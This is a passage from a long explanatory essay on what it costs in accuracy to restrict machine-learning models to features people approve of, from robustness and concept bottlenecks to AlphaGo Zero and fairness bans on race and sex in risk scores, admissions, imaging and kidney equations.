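The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the robust figures have barely changed since the human study, in which people scored about 90% on CIFAR-10. The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. Where Bunzel could compare models of the same design, robust ones were less accurate by 4 to 14 points on average, depending on the images and the limit. Some of that loss may come from the training method, which needs more data and computing, rather than from giving up patterns people cannot see. The loss is also smaller when the limit is less demanding for the model. With the 0.5 cap on the combined change, the most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 95.5% on ordinary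 images and 87.3% under attack.

Whether excluding non-robust features is worth the lost accuracy depends on whether anyone will attack the model. Buckner describes a face-recognition system that mistook a man for the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time when he wore specially patterned glasses. A face-recognition door lock should not depend on features that a pair of glasses can reverse. But a hospital that takes its own X-rays has less reason to fear that someone will alter their pixels, and a ban on faint patterns could make its diagnoses less accurate. The hospital can still test such a pattern on other hospitals' X-rays, even if people cannot see it.

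## What it costs in accuracy to restrict a model to features people approve

Robust image classifiers are less accurate on ordinary photographs partly because they don't use some of the evidence that predicts the label. Any other rule about which evidence a model may use can also reduce accuracy, though sometimes the rule brings a gain that outweighs the loss.

### Why removing evidence cannot help by itself

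If training data is unlimited, the model meets the same kind of cases in use as in training, and training always finds the best possible rule, then restricting the model to approved features may lower its best achievable accuracy but cannot raise it. A model with more features can still follow the best rule that uses only the approved ones.

Suppose 60% of the patients who look alike on the approved features have a disease. The best guess for all of them is "disease", which is right 60% of the time. Now suppose an unfamiliar feature splits them into two equal groups, with disease rates of 90% and 30%. The best guess becomes "disease" for the first group and "healthy" for the second, which is right 80% of the time. If the rates were 65% and 55%, the best guess would still be "disease" for both groups, so banning the feature would not reduce accuracy, though it would make the model's risk estimates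 less precise.

A restriction can therefore raise accuracy only if one of the assumptions is false. With few examples, a model may mistake chance patterns for evidence, and a restriction leaves fewer such patterns to find. If conditions change, the restriction may ban a feature that would have failed, like the gray squares. Training may also produce a worse rule than the data would support.

Even then, a restriction may not help. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a feature can do harm even if it adds no information at all. In their smallest example, the answer is y = 2·z1 + 2·z2, and an extra feature s = z1 + α·z2 merely repeats what z1 and z2 already contain. The only training example has z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. It reveals nothing about the weight of z2, and many sets of weights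 fit it. Training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares:

| | Weights | Sum of squares | Effective weight of z2 (correct value: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without s | 2 on z1, 0 on z2 | 4 | 0 |
| With s | 1 on z1, 0 on z2, 1 on s | 2 | α |

Removing s makes the model worse if α is 1.5, because the model with s is then nearly right about z2, but it makes the model better if α is −1. Nobody could tell from the training data whether removing s would help, because the two models differ only in a situation the data do not cover. Removing one suspect feature can also increase reliance on another. In a collection of celebrity photographs, a model trained without hair color became more sensitive to whether the person wore earrings.

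Khani and Liang found a way to avoid much of the loss in accuracy. The model that uses every feature labels many unlabeled examples, and the restricted model also learns from those labels. In their experiments, the restricted model was then about as accurate on average as the full one, and changing the spurious feature no longer affected it.

### When a ban on an unfamiliar feature pays

Suppose that a developer has to choose between two features. A familiar one that experts understand is right 85% of the time. An unfamiliar one is right 95% of the time in the training data, but if it is an artifact, it will be right only 50% of the time in use. If p is the probability that it is an artifact, the expected accuracy of using it is

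0.95 · (1 − p) + 0.50 · p = 0.95 − 0.45p

The familiar feature gives 0.85, so a ban on the unfamiliar one pays when p is above 0.10/0.45, or about 22%. In general,

break-even p = gain / (gain + loss)

where the gain is the accuracy that the unfamiliar feature adds if it is real (here 10 points) and the loss is the accuracy it costs if it is an artifact (here 35 points). The break-even point moves a great deal with the figures.

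| Familiar feature | Unfamiliar feature, if real | Unfamiliar feature, if an artifact | A ban pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 50% | 22% |
| 85% | 88% | 50% | 8% |
| 70% | 95% | 50% | 56% |
| 85% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| 85% | 95% | 20% | 13% |

Banning an unfamiliar feature is easy to defend when the feature adds little accuracy, but hard to defend when the features experts use are poor predictors, as they are for telling a man's retina from a woman's. An artifact whose correlation with the outcome reverses when the model is deployed, as in the last row, is worse than one that stops being predictive.

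Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose half of 100 patients are sick, and that missing a disease does 5 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. If each rule's errors are split evenly between the two kinds, the break-even point stays at 22%, because the harm from each rule is proportional to its number of errors. But an artifact may produce only one kind of error. For example, a network that recognizes a collapsed lung by the chest tube would miss the untreated patients. If all 50 of the artifact's errors are missed diseases, they do 250 units of harm, compared with 45 for the familiar feature and 15 for the unfamiliar one if it is real. Banning the unfamiliar feature then reduces expected harm when p, the probability that it is an artifact, is above 13%. If all 50 are false alarms, they do only 50 units of harm, and a ban reduces expected harm only when p is above 86%.

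These calculations assume that nobody notices the failure. If a hospital instead checks its results and returns to the familiar feature after the first tenth of its patients, average accuracy in the artifact case is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 85% = 81.5%, and the break-even point rises from 22% to 74%. So monitoring can prevent much of the loss that a ban would prevent, without giving up the feature, provided that the true answers arrive quickly and the early errors are tolerable. Where answers take ten years, the original 22% is the better guide. In either case someone has to estimate p, and the best way is to test on outside data or matched patients.

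### Restrictions that cost nothing

Restricting a model to approved features may reduce its accuracy only slightly, because many different rules often fit the data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) defines the *Rashomon set* as every model of a given type whose error on the data is within some margin ε of the best model's error. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and ε is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong up to 11% of the time. If any of them uses only approved features, the restriction raises the error on those data by at most 1 percentage point.

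Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noisy problems, in which the same input can lead to different outcomes, tend to have large Rashomon sets, or sets of models that perform about equally well. Noise makes complicated models generalize badly, so developers have to choose among simpler ones, many of which perform similarly. A large set is likely to include a model that people can read. Rudin saw this when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from old cable records and repair tickets. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers could read the simpler model and point out problems in the data, which improved accuracy.

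Rudin does not expect the same for images and language, where the input nearly always determines the answer and very large networks dominate. The argument is also about model simplicity, and a simple model can still depend on a feature that experts reject. For example, a Rashomon set may contain many readable models, all of which use the asthma column.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes 100 versions of a language model trained to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions differed only in their random starting points, and all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between these ratings and the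 share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions and had little to do with the test score. A developer could therefore have chosen a version with weaker stereotypes and lost almost no measured accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which using the bad feature improves accuracy on the training data. Surgeons draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect of being cancer, and their suspicion may be based on information that isn't in the photograph. The most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink, so forbidding it will lower the test score. The lower score is not a reason to allow the ink, because a model that helps with diagnosis will be given photographs taken before anyone has marked the lesions.

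### Human marks when examples are scarce

When data are scarce, correct guidance about which features to use can replace many training examples. Ross and colleagues tested this on the Toy Color dataset, whose two classes differ in both the corner pixels and the top row. Their network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy without this guidance, but fewer than 100 when they penalized it for using anything except the corners.

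Two other masks also reduced the amount of training data needed. One penalized the three top-row pixels, and the other penalized everything else. But penalizing only the corners made accuracy worse until the training set was fairly large. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn. With four colors, the corners can match in only 4 ways, while three pixels can all differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. All three masks left a perfectly accurate rule available, but the corner mask excluded the easier rule and did little to narrow the search, since it still permitted most of the image.

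Having people mark the important evidence is expensive, which reduces the advantage of using their marks. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), which trains systems to imitate demonstrations from camera images, has a vision-language model mark the important objects instead. It reports many of the benefits of human marks, including learning from less data, but the quality of the marks then depends on the model that makes them.

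### Matching human attention

Researchers can also ask whether accurate models of photographs use the same evidence as people without being told to. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with maps from an online game in which players revealed the parts of a picture they thought would help a partner recognize the object. The researchers scored each network by how well its input gradients matched the players' maps, where 100% means the network agreed with the players as well as the players agreed with each other.

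The network that best matched people scored 38%. Among networks more accurate than that one, the match with people fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network classified 85.8% of the pictures correctly and scored 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Fel and colleagues think it equally likely that the newer networks have surpassed people or that they are exploiting shortcuts in the collection.

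They then trained four networks with an added loss that rewards gradients resembling the human maps. A vision transformer, a type of network with few built-in assumptions about images, went from 28.7% to 72.6% agreement, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Two other networks improved similarly, while the fourth gained almost no accuracy. So the falling agreement among the 84 networks does not mean that using human-like evidence must lower accuracy. But they compared these networks with ones trained without maps, and in visual question answering, random marks had raised accuracy as much as human ones, so the extra accuracy may not come from human knowledge.

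There is some evidence that retraining changed more than the heat maps. The researchers showed 199 people pictures with only part of the important area visible, gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal, and tested the networks on the same pictures. The retrained transformer's accuracy rose with the visible area much as people's did, although its training had not required this.

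*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) includes the missing kind of control. A vision transformer trained on records of where people looked matched human gaze better than one trained on the same records shuffled among the pictures. This shows that the match depends on real human data, but not whether it improves classification. The gains were largest on pictures where people disagreed about where to look, probably because the untrained model already matched people fairly well on the others.

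Other results from 2026 are more mixed. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) describes a model that processes an image through a few small glimpses. The component that contributed most to accuracy made the glimpses less like human eye movements, but two other components restored much of the likeness with little loss of accuracy. In *CheXthought* (2026), training a model on the places where radiologists looked failed to make it attend to them. Across 300 new chest X-rays, the correlation between its heat maps and the radiologists' attention fell from 0.083 to −0.004. When a model does not follow the restriction, its accuracy can't be used to measure how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

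### Models that must answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has this restriction built in. One part estimates a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak", and another predicts the label from those estimates alone. People can read and correct the estimates. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 bird photographs.

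The knee result is less surprising than it looks because the label was the radiologists' Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which depends mainly on a few named signs. The same signs would have explained much less of the pain that patients report.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined why concept models do so well on the bird photographs that are their usual test. They trained classifiers only on the concepts that a person had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified the correct species out of 200 in 37.5% of photographs, while reported accuracies for concept models are commonly above 70%.

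The difference comes partly from the training labels. Developers usually give every photograph of a species the same concepts, chosen by majority vote, even if the bird's tail is hidden. These labels disagree with the annotations for the individual photograph about 18% of the time. A model can therefore score well on the concepts by recognizing the species from the whole picture and listing its usual features. Its score for "curved beak" would then reflect the species in general, so correcting that score after looking at the beak would not have the intended effect.

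When Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept score to a small patch of the photograph, the accuracy of a classifier using the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, models often based their scores for the wings and tail on the head. The 29-point drop is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by relying strictly on these concepts. Better annotations might reduce the loss, since a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and yes-or-no labels may leave out gradations that a model can detect.

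Developers can recover lost accuracy in several ways. One is a side channel, which passes extra, unlabeled information to the final answer. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes side channels as a response to the limit set by the concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that part of the answer then depends on information people can't read, and instead trains the bottleneck to imitate a more accurate unrestricted network.

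Another way is to change the list of concepts, as *AnyBottle* (2026) does by selecting a small set for each task without human annotation. Across six image collections, it matched its unrestricted teacher network on most, came within two points on two, and did better on one collection of flowers. A short list of named concepts can therefore be enough if developers choose it for its accuracy, but an expert's list made in advance is not guaranteed to be accurate enough. The bird study also gives reason to check whether each concept's score still measures what its name suggests.

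### When conditions change

Restricting a concept model to relevant features can also improve its performance. In a standard test, most training photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, and the difficult cases are birds against the opposite background. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that retraining two models with only bird-related concepts raised their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.06 to 0.13 on the difficult cases and by 0.02 and 0.04 overall. Deleting the weights of the background concepts without retraining worked badly. It greatly improved results for landbirds on water but worsened them for waterbirds on both backgrounds, because the model had never learned to recognize waterbirds by other means.

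The background there was chosen to mislead, whereas Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested naturally occurring changes. They collected 16 prediction tasks from records on subjects such as health, employment and education, each with data from different groups of people. Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they selected the features that clearly influence each outcome. For diabetes, they selected 4 of 25 features, including education and past smoking. They left out high blood pressure because diabetes tends to cause it.

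In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models limited to causes of the outcome, on both the original groups and the new ones. They also lost no more accuracy than the limited models when applied to the new groups. Models that used a longer list, which included probable causes, did better than those limited to the short list but worse than those that used everything. Adding features that the outcome causes, such as high blood pressure, also improved accuracy on new groups. Nastl and Hardt's simulations suggest that limiting a model to causes helps only when conditions change a great deal, and they conclude that anyone who recommends the restriction should show that it works on real data.

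Their result is strong evidence against the assumption that expert-approved features are safer by default. It does not cover cases like the asthma rule, where using the model itself changes the conditions, because the groups differed for reasons unrelated to any model.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known case for letting a system go beyond human knowledge comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and received only the rules and the positions of the stones.

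AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. At each turn, a search guided by its neural network tried many continuations and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

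That score exaggerates the effect of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues estimated that two design changes each added about 600 Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because it used nearly the same method but started from human games and included features designed by people. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 to Master's 4,858 and won their match 89 games to 11.

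The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It played better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Judging the two by their agreement with experts would therefore have favored the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that professionals had not known. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, treats AlphaGo's mixture of human examples and self-play as superseded by learning from scratch.

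Go comes close to meeting all the assumptions of the information argument. The program could generate as many examples as it needed (29 million games in the longer training run), the rules never changed, and every game had a clear winner. The early lead of the network trained on human moves also fits the argument, since examples were still few. A hospital cannot generate examples this way to learn which patients would have died at home, so its doctors' knowledge stays useful for much longer.

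## Forbidding accurate features because their use is unfair

Normative objections to accurate features, such as the objection to hiring people by their musical taste, usually concern traits like race, sex and age, or features closely tied to them. People defend these objections with several arguments.

### Why an accurate feature may be unfair

Many people think it is wrong to penalize someone for a trait they did not choose. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) connect this idea to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should be held responsible for their voluntary choices but not for their circumstances. Their example comes from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its questionnaire includes a question about whether the defendant's father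 or mother was ever arrested.

Lack of choice alone is too broad a reason to forbid a feature. Nobody chooses to be 80 or to have asthma, yet a hospital that ignored age and asthma would treat its patients worse. Lack of choice seems to matter mainly when the prediction leads to a burden, such as a higher price or a night in jail. Choice is also a matter of degree. For example, a person's arrest record depends partly on where the police patrol.

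Another argument is that people have a right to be judged as individuals. In the 1970s the Los Angeles water and power department made its female employees pay almost 15% more into the pension fund than men because women live longer on average, which nobody disputed. The US Supreme Court ruled for the women in 1978 (*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*), since many of them would not outlive the average man and the law protects individuals rather than groups.

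The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has answered the demand to judge people as individuals by pointing out that every statistical prediction judges them as members of a group. A driver with two accidents pays more for insurance because other drivers with two accidents tend to have a third. Adding features makes the group smaller but never reduces it to one person. A more defensible version of the argument is that decision makers should consider what they can learn about the person before they rely on a group average, which usually means using more features. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighborhood and ignores income and credit history. Its estimates can be right on average for every neighborhood, but the bank still discriminates, because without that evidence it refuses creditworthy minority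 applicants who live in risky neighborhoods.

The correlation may also result from an injustice. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people have a duty not to compound earlier wrongs, and gives the example of insurers who refused to cover battered women because they were more likely to be hurt again. The prediction was accurate, but acting on it added to the harm the victims had already suffered. Income, schooling and health all partly reflect past injustice, however, so a strict duty would rule out most useful data. Hellman treats the duty as a reason that other reasons can outweigh.

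Using a feature can also make the injustice worse. COMPAS asks how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that if judges give longer sentences to people whose friends have criminal records, more people will have friends with criminal records, and the next set of data will seem to confirm the rule. Of the four arguments, this one depends most on facts that researchers could check. It also depends on how judges use the prediction, since a court that used the same score to offer drug treatment or help finding work might weaken the cycle.

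### Evidence that courts exclude

Courts have long refused to hear some relevant evidence. American federal judges may exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, and prosecutors generally may not use earlier crimes to argue that the defendant is the kind of person who would commit this one. These rules are mostly meant to protect accuracy, because lawmakers feared that jurors would give such evidence too much weight. A model that learns from data how much weight to give each feature needs this protection less.

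Other rules exclude evidence even when nobody doubts it. American courts usually exclude drugs found in an illegal search, to deter the police from searching illegally. A defendant's confidential statements to a lawyer are excluded even if they amount to a full confession. A normative ban on a feature resembles these rules because its supporters accept less accurate decisions to serve another goal.

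Courts usually exclude further evidence that the police found only because of an illegal search, since the ban on illegally obtained evidence would otherwise be easy to get around. A ban on using race has the same problem, because a model can use other features that carry information about race. Courts also apply different rules to different decisions. A prosecutor may be unable to mention a defendant's criminal record at trial, but a judge can consider it at a bail hearing or sentencing, where most rules of evidence do not apply. Unlike a jury, which has to decide what the defendant did, a judge setting bail has to predict what the defendant will do.

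### Which inputs people consider fair

Lawmakers have settled the question for a few traits, and researchers can ask the public about other features. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016) asked 100 American crowd workers about nine features that a model could use to predict whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime. For each feature, the workers said whether using it was fair, whether it would be fair if it made the prediction more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk. The table shows the share who answered "fair" for six of the nine.

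| Input | With no further information | If it adds accuracy | If it raises Black people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of earlier offenses | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Degree of the current charge | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Number of juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Many people's objection is therefore not absolute. Support for using gender and race about doubled when the workers could assume that doing so would improve accuracy. But the workers' views may differ from those of the people the model would affect, since only 3 of the 100 workers were Black, compared with 51% of the defendants in the data.

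In 2018, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed more people, asking 196 crowd workers and 380 people chosen to resemble the US population whether it was fair to use ten kinds of COMPAS questions in bail decisions, and why. Among the crowd workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charge and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. Support was lower for drug use (68%), personality (46%), the safety of the neighborhood (30%), the criminal history of family and friends (26%), and education and behavior at school (21%). A majority considered five of the ten unfair, though none of them is a trait that discrimination law protects.

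In a pilot survey, people cited relevance more than any other reason, in 74% of answers. In the main survey, respondents rated each input on eight properties, such as whether it was reliable, private or a matter of choice. From those ratings, a simple model with one set of weights for everybody predicted whether a person would call the input fair, with 88% accuracy for the crowd workers and 87% for the other group. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mostly about the facts, especially about causes. Respondents agreed least on whether an input would lead to worse outcomes for a protected group, or was a result of belonging to one.

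If so, better data might settle some disputes. People may also do the reverse and call an input irrelevant because they dislike it. The researchers tested for one form of this by asking a separate group about the properties without mentioning fairness, and got nearly the same ratings. So asking about fairness did not change the answers, but people may already have had an opinion about an input.

Judgments of fairness also vary with political views. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018), 200 workers judged each input, and very conservative workers considered the inputs fairer than very liberal workers did. The very liberal workers also lowered their ratings much more when an input increased racial disparities. A rule based on average opinion would therefore depend on whom the researchers asked.

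*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports an objection to this whole approach from Alice Xiang and Deborah Raji, who think computer scientists use "procedural fairness" too narrowly. For lawyers, a fair procedure involves the laws that guide a decision and the system around it. A defendant who cannot challenge a wrong entry in the record has not had a fair procedure, even if everyone approves of the model's inputs.

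### The accuracy lost by dropping disliked inputs

To measure the cost, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues needed a fairness score for a whole model. They defined it as

process fairness = people who accept every input the model uses / all people asked

A single unpopular input therefore limits the score, so a model that uses race cannot score above 21%. The researchers trained a model on each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of the nine inputs.

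A model with no inputs, which gives everyone the more common answer, was right 55.6% of the time. The most accurate model was right 68.1% of the time, but only 12% of the workers accepted all its inputs. Without race, gender and age, the best accuracy was 64.5%. That is about 36 more mistakes per 1,000 defendants than the most accurate model made, and it loses more than a quarter of that model's improvement over using no inputs. A model that used only the number of earlier offenses was right 63.0% of the time, and 95% of the workers accepted it.

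The follow-up study shows that most of this loss comes from excluding age. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gradually relaxed the limit on unfairness, accuracy jumped as soon as the limit allowed age. It rose little after that, so race and gender added almost nothing to what the other inputs already supplied. Fewer people object to using age than race, yet dropping age from this model reduces accuracy far more. The researchers found a similar conflict between accuracy and approval in New York police data, where the models used up to 30 facts about a street stop to predict whether the person was carrying an illegal weapon.

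In both datasets, models that used inputs widely judged fair also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that these inputs happened to be only weakly related to race, and warn that this may not hold elsewhere. The measure also favors uninformative models, since a model that gives everyone the same answer has equal error rates and uses no inputs that people could object to.

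### Women and sex-blind risk scores

Corbett-Davies and Goel compared COMPAS scores with reoffending rates for male and female defendants in Broward County. COMPAS scored defendants from 1 to 10 without regard to sex. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point difference held across the scale. It arises because women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model that has to use one rule for both overestimates the risk for women and underestimates it for men.

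Suppose a judge wants to detain defendants only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Detention is then worthwhile if

risk of a new crime ≥ cost of detaining a person / benefit of preventing a crime

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detention does harm, detention is justified only when the risk of a crime is above 50%. A judge who assumes that a score of 7 means a risk above 50% will detain women who score 7, although their risk is below 50%.

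The sex-blind score can also lead a judge to jail more people than public safety requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that 48% of women with a score of 7 would reoffend if released, and 55% of men with a 6. A judge who detains everyone with a 7 or higher holds these women and releases these men. Detaining 100 of the women prevents 48 from reoffending, but detaining 87 of the men would prevent about as many. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore describe the sex-blind rule as discrimination against women.

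Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man argued that using his sex at sentencing violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the claim because including sex made the prediction more accurate, which it thought also benefited defendants. It did not decide whether the practice violates equal protection.

The men in the example might still object, because under the sex-aware rule a man with a score of 6 goes to jail while a woman with the same record goes home. Like the women in the pension case, he could complain that he is treated differently mostly because of a group average. The same reasoning would justify higher scores for a racial group with a higher reoffending rate, which few people who accept the Wisconsin tools would want. Avoiding harm to women can be a reason to use sex as a feature, but greater accuracy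 is not always a sufficient reason.

The data record whom the police arrested again, not who reoffended. Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that for minor offenses, such as drug use, the police arrest and courts convict Black and white people at different rates for the same behavior. A model that uses race would treat that difference as a difference in behavior. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which are probably less biased. The same problem would arise with sex if the police are more lenient with women.

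### Using race to choose students

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) extend the argument to race and college admissions. They argue that a preference for fairness should never change how a college predicts students' success, only how it uses the predictions. A college that wants more Black students can admit them at a lower predicted score. If it removes race from the model instead, it may predict less accurately and admit fewer Black students, ones less likely to succeed, or both.

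The same evidence can mean different things in different groups. Suppose Black applicants have had less coaching for admission tests, so that their test results predict their future grades less well than other applicants' do, and their school marks predict them better. A race-blind model weights both kinds of evidence to suit the majority, so it ranks the Black applicants in the wrong order. A college that wanted to admit 100 of them would then choose the wrong 100. In an example with real data, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including race could improve both the diversity of the class and its academic results.

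This depends on the college wanting that diversity. If a college applies one cutoff to everyone, adding race to the model might lower the predictions for Black applicants and keep more of them out. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues propose making ill-intentioned decision makers disclose their algorithms while leaving the training unrestricted. They argue that, with this disclosure, algorithms lead to less discrimination than human decision makers do.

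Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) generalized the argument in a rewritten version of the 2018 paper. They studied a family of fairness rules that limit the effect of race on decisions, including its effect through schooling and test scores. They proved that such rules almost always lead a college to admit a class that is both less diverse and less prepared than one it could have chosen. One well-known rule would force the college to admit every applicant with equal probability. They also discuss diabetes screening, where interests conflict less. People of Asian descent tend to develop diabetes at a lower weight, so a race-blind rule based on age and weight would miss some who need a test. Banning the use of race would harm the group the ban was meant to protect and do little for other patients.

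### Proxies

A developer can easily implement a ban on race or sex by deleting the column from the model's data. But some of the remaining features may be proxies, which carry information about the forbidden one. Literacy tests, for example, did not mention race, but American states once used them to keep Black citizens from voting.

Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that anyone can define proxies well enough to ban them. Almost every useful feature correlates somewhat with race or sex, and some that correlate strongly, such as education in hiring, are legitimate. Lawyers tend to ask whether the decision maker meant the feature as a substitute for race or sex, but a training procedure has no intentions.

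Banning the most obvious proxies for group membership does not help much, because a model can combine many weak ones that would not look suspicious individually. Suppose a feature is present in 60% of one group and 40% of another, and the groups are equally large. Guessing someone's group from that feature is right 60% of the time. With 25 such features that vary independently within each group, going by the majority of them is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time.

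Deleting the sex column can even make a model give proxies for sex too much weight. Suppose a driver's yearly claims come to €400, plus €100 for a large engine and another €100 if the driver is a man. Half the drivers are men, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women have large engines. Average claims are then €580 for drivers with large engines and €420 for drivers with small ones. A model trained without the sex column therefore adds €160 for a large engine, although the engine itself accounts for only €100.

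The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a remedy in 2011. The developer trains the model with the forbidden feature included, so that it learns the right price for the engine, and then enters the feature's average value for every customer when using the model.

| Pricing method | Large engine | Small engine | Average man pays more than average woman by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses engine and sex | €600 (men), €500 (women) | €500 (men), €400 (women) | €160 |
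| Sex deleted before training | €580 | €420 | €96 |
| Sex used in training, same value for all in use | €550 | €450 | €60 |

All three methods collect the same total. The last one removes the part of the engine's effect that came from its correlation with sex, and keeps the €60 that comes from men's larger engines. It requires the insurer to record each customer's sex in the training data, so a ban on collecting that information would make it impossible.

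### Race in X-rays

A person can read the list of features on an insurance form and look for proxies, but an image has no such list. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to see in a scan. The networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and up to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

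The researchers tested the obvious explanations. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, left the AUC at about 0.95. The networks also predicted race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, so differences in equipment cannot be the whole explanation.

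They then degraded the images. Reducing them to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. One filter removed all the broad shapes and kept only fine texture. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the result was an X-ray, but the network could still predict race. In most cases the networks did nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

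An annotation mask cannot enforce a ban on this feature, because nobody can point to it and it is almost everywhere in the image. The model's heat maps don't reveal it either, since no region consistently stood out. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that making such models "colorblind" may be impossible. They recommend that developers record patients' race, compare the model's results across racial groups, and train it to reduce the differences.

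They go further than their evidence when they write that models appear to use race to produce different results for different groups. They trained their networks to predict race. A network trained to find pneumonia might contain the same information and not use it, and the study did not test for this. Several of the 27 studies reviewed in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) did report more missed diagnoses or lower accuracy for minority patients. But many of the 27 did not compare accuracy between racial groups, and such gaps can also arise when a model had few minority patients to learn from.

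### Race in kidney equations

Doctors removed race from a widely used formula for kidney function within a few years, and the effects are well documented. The kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so laboratories measure its level and use an equation to estimate the filtration rate, which is roughly 100 in a healthy young adult and falls as the kidneys fail. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than others with the same measured filtration. The 2009 equation therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159.

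The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients can usually start collecting time on the transplant waiting list once their kidney filtration rate is 20 or lower. A Black patient with an estimated rate of 22 would have had an estimate of 22/1.159 = 19 without the multiplier, and would have qualified.

In 2021 a team led by Lesley Inker published new equations in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and compared several of them with directly measured filtration. The figures are median errors, in milliliters per minute for a body of standard size.

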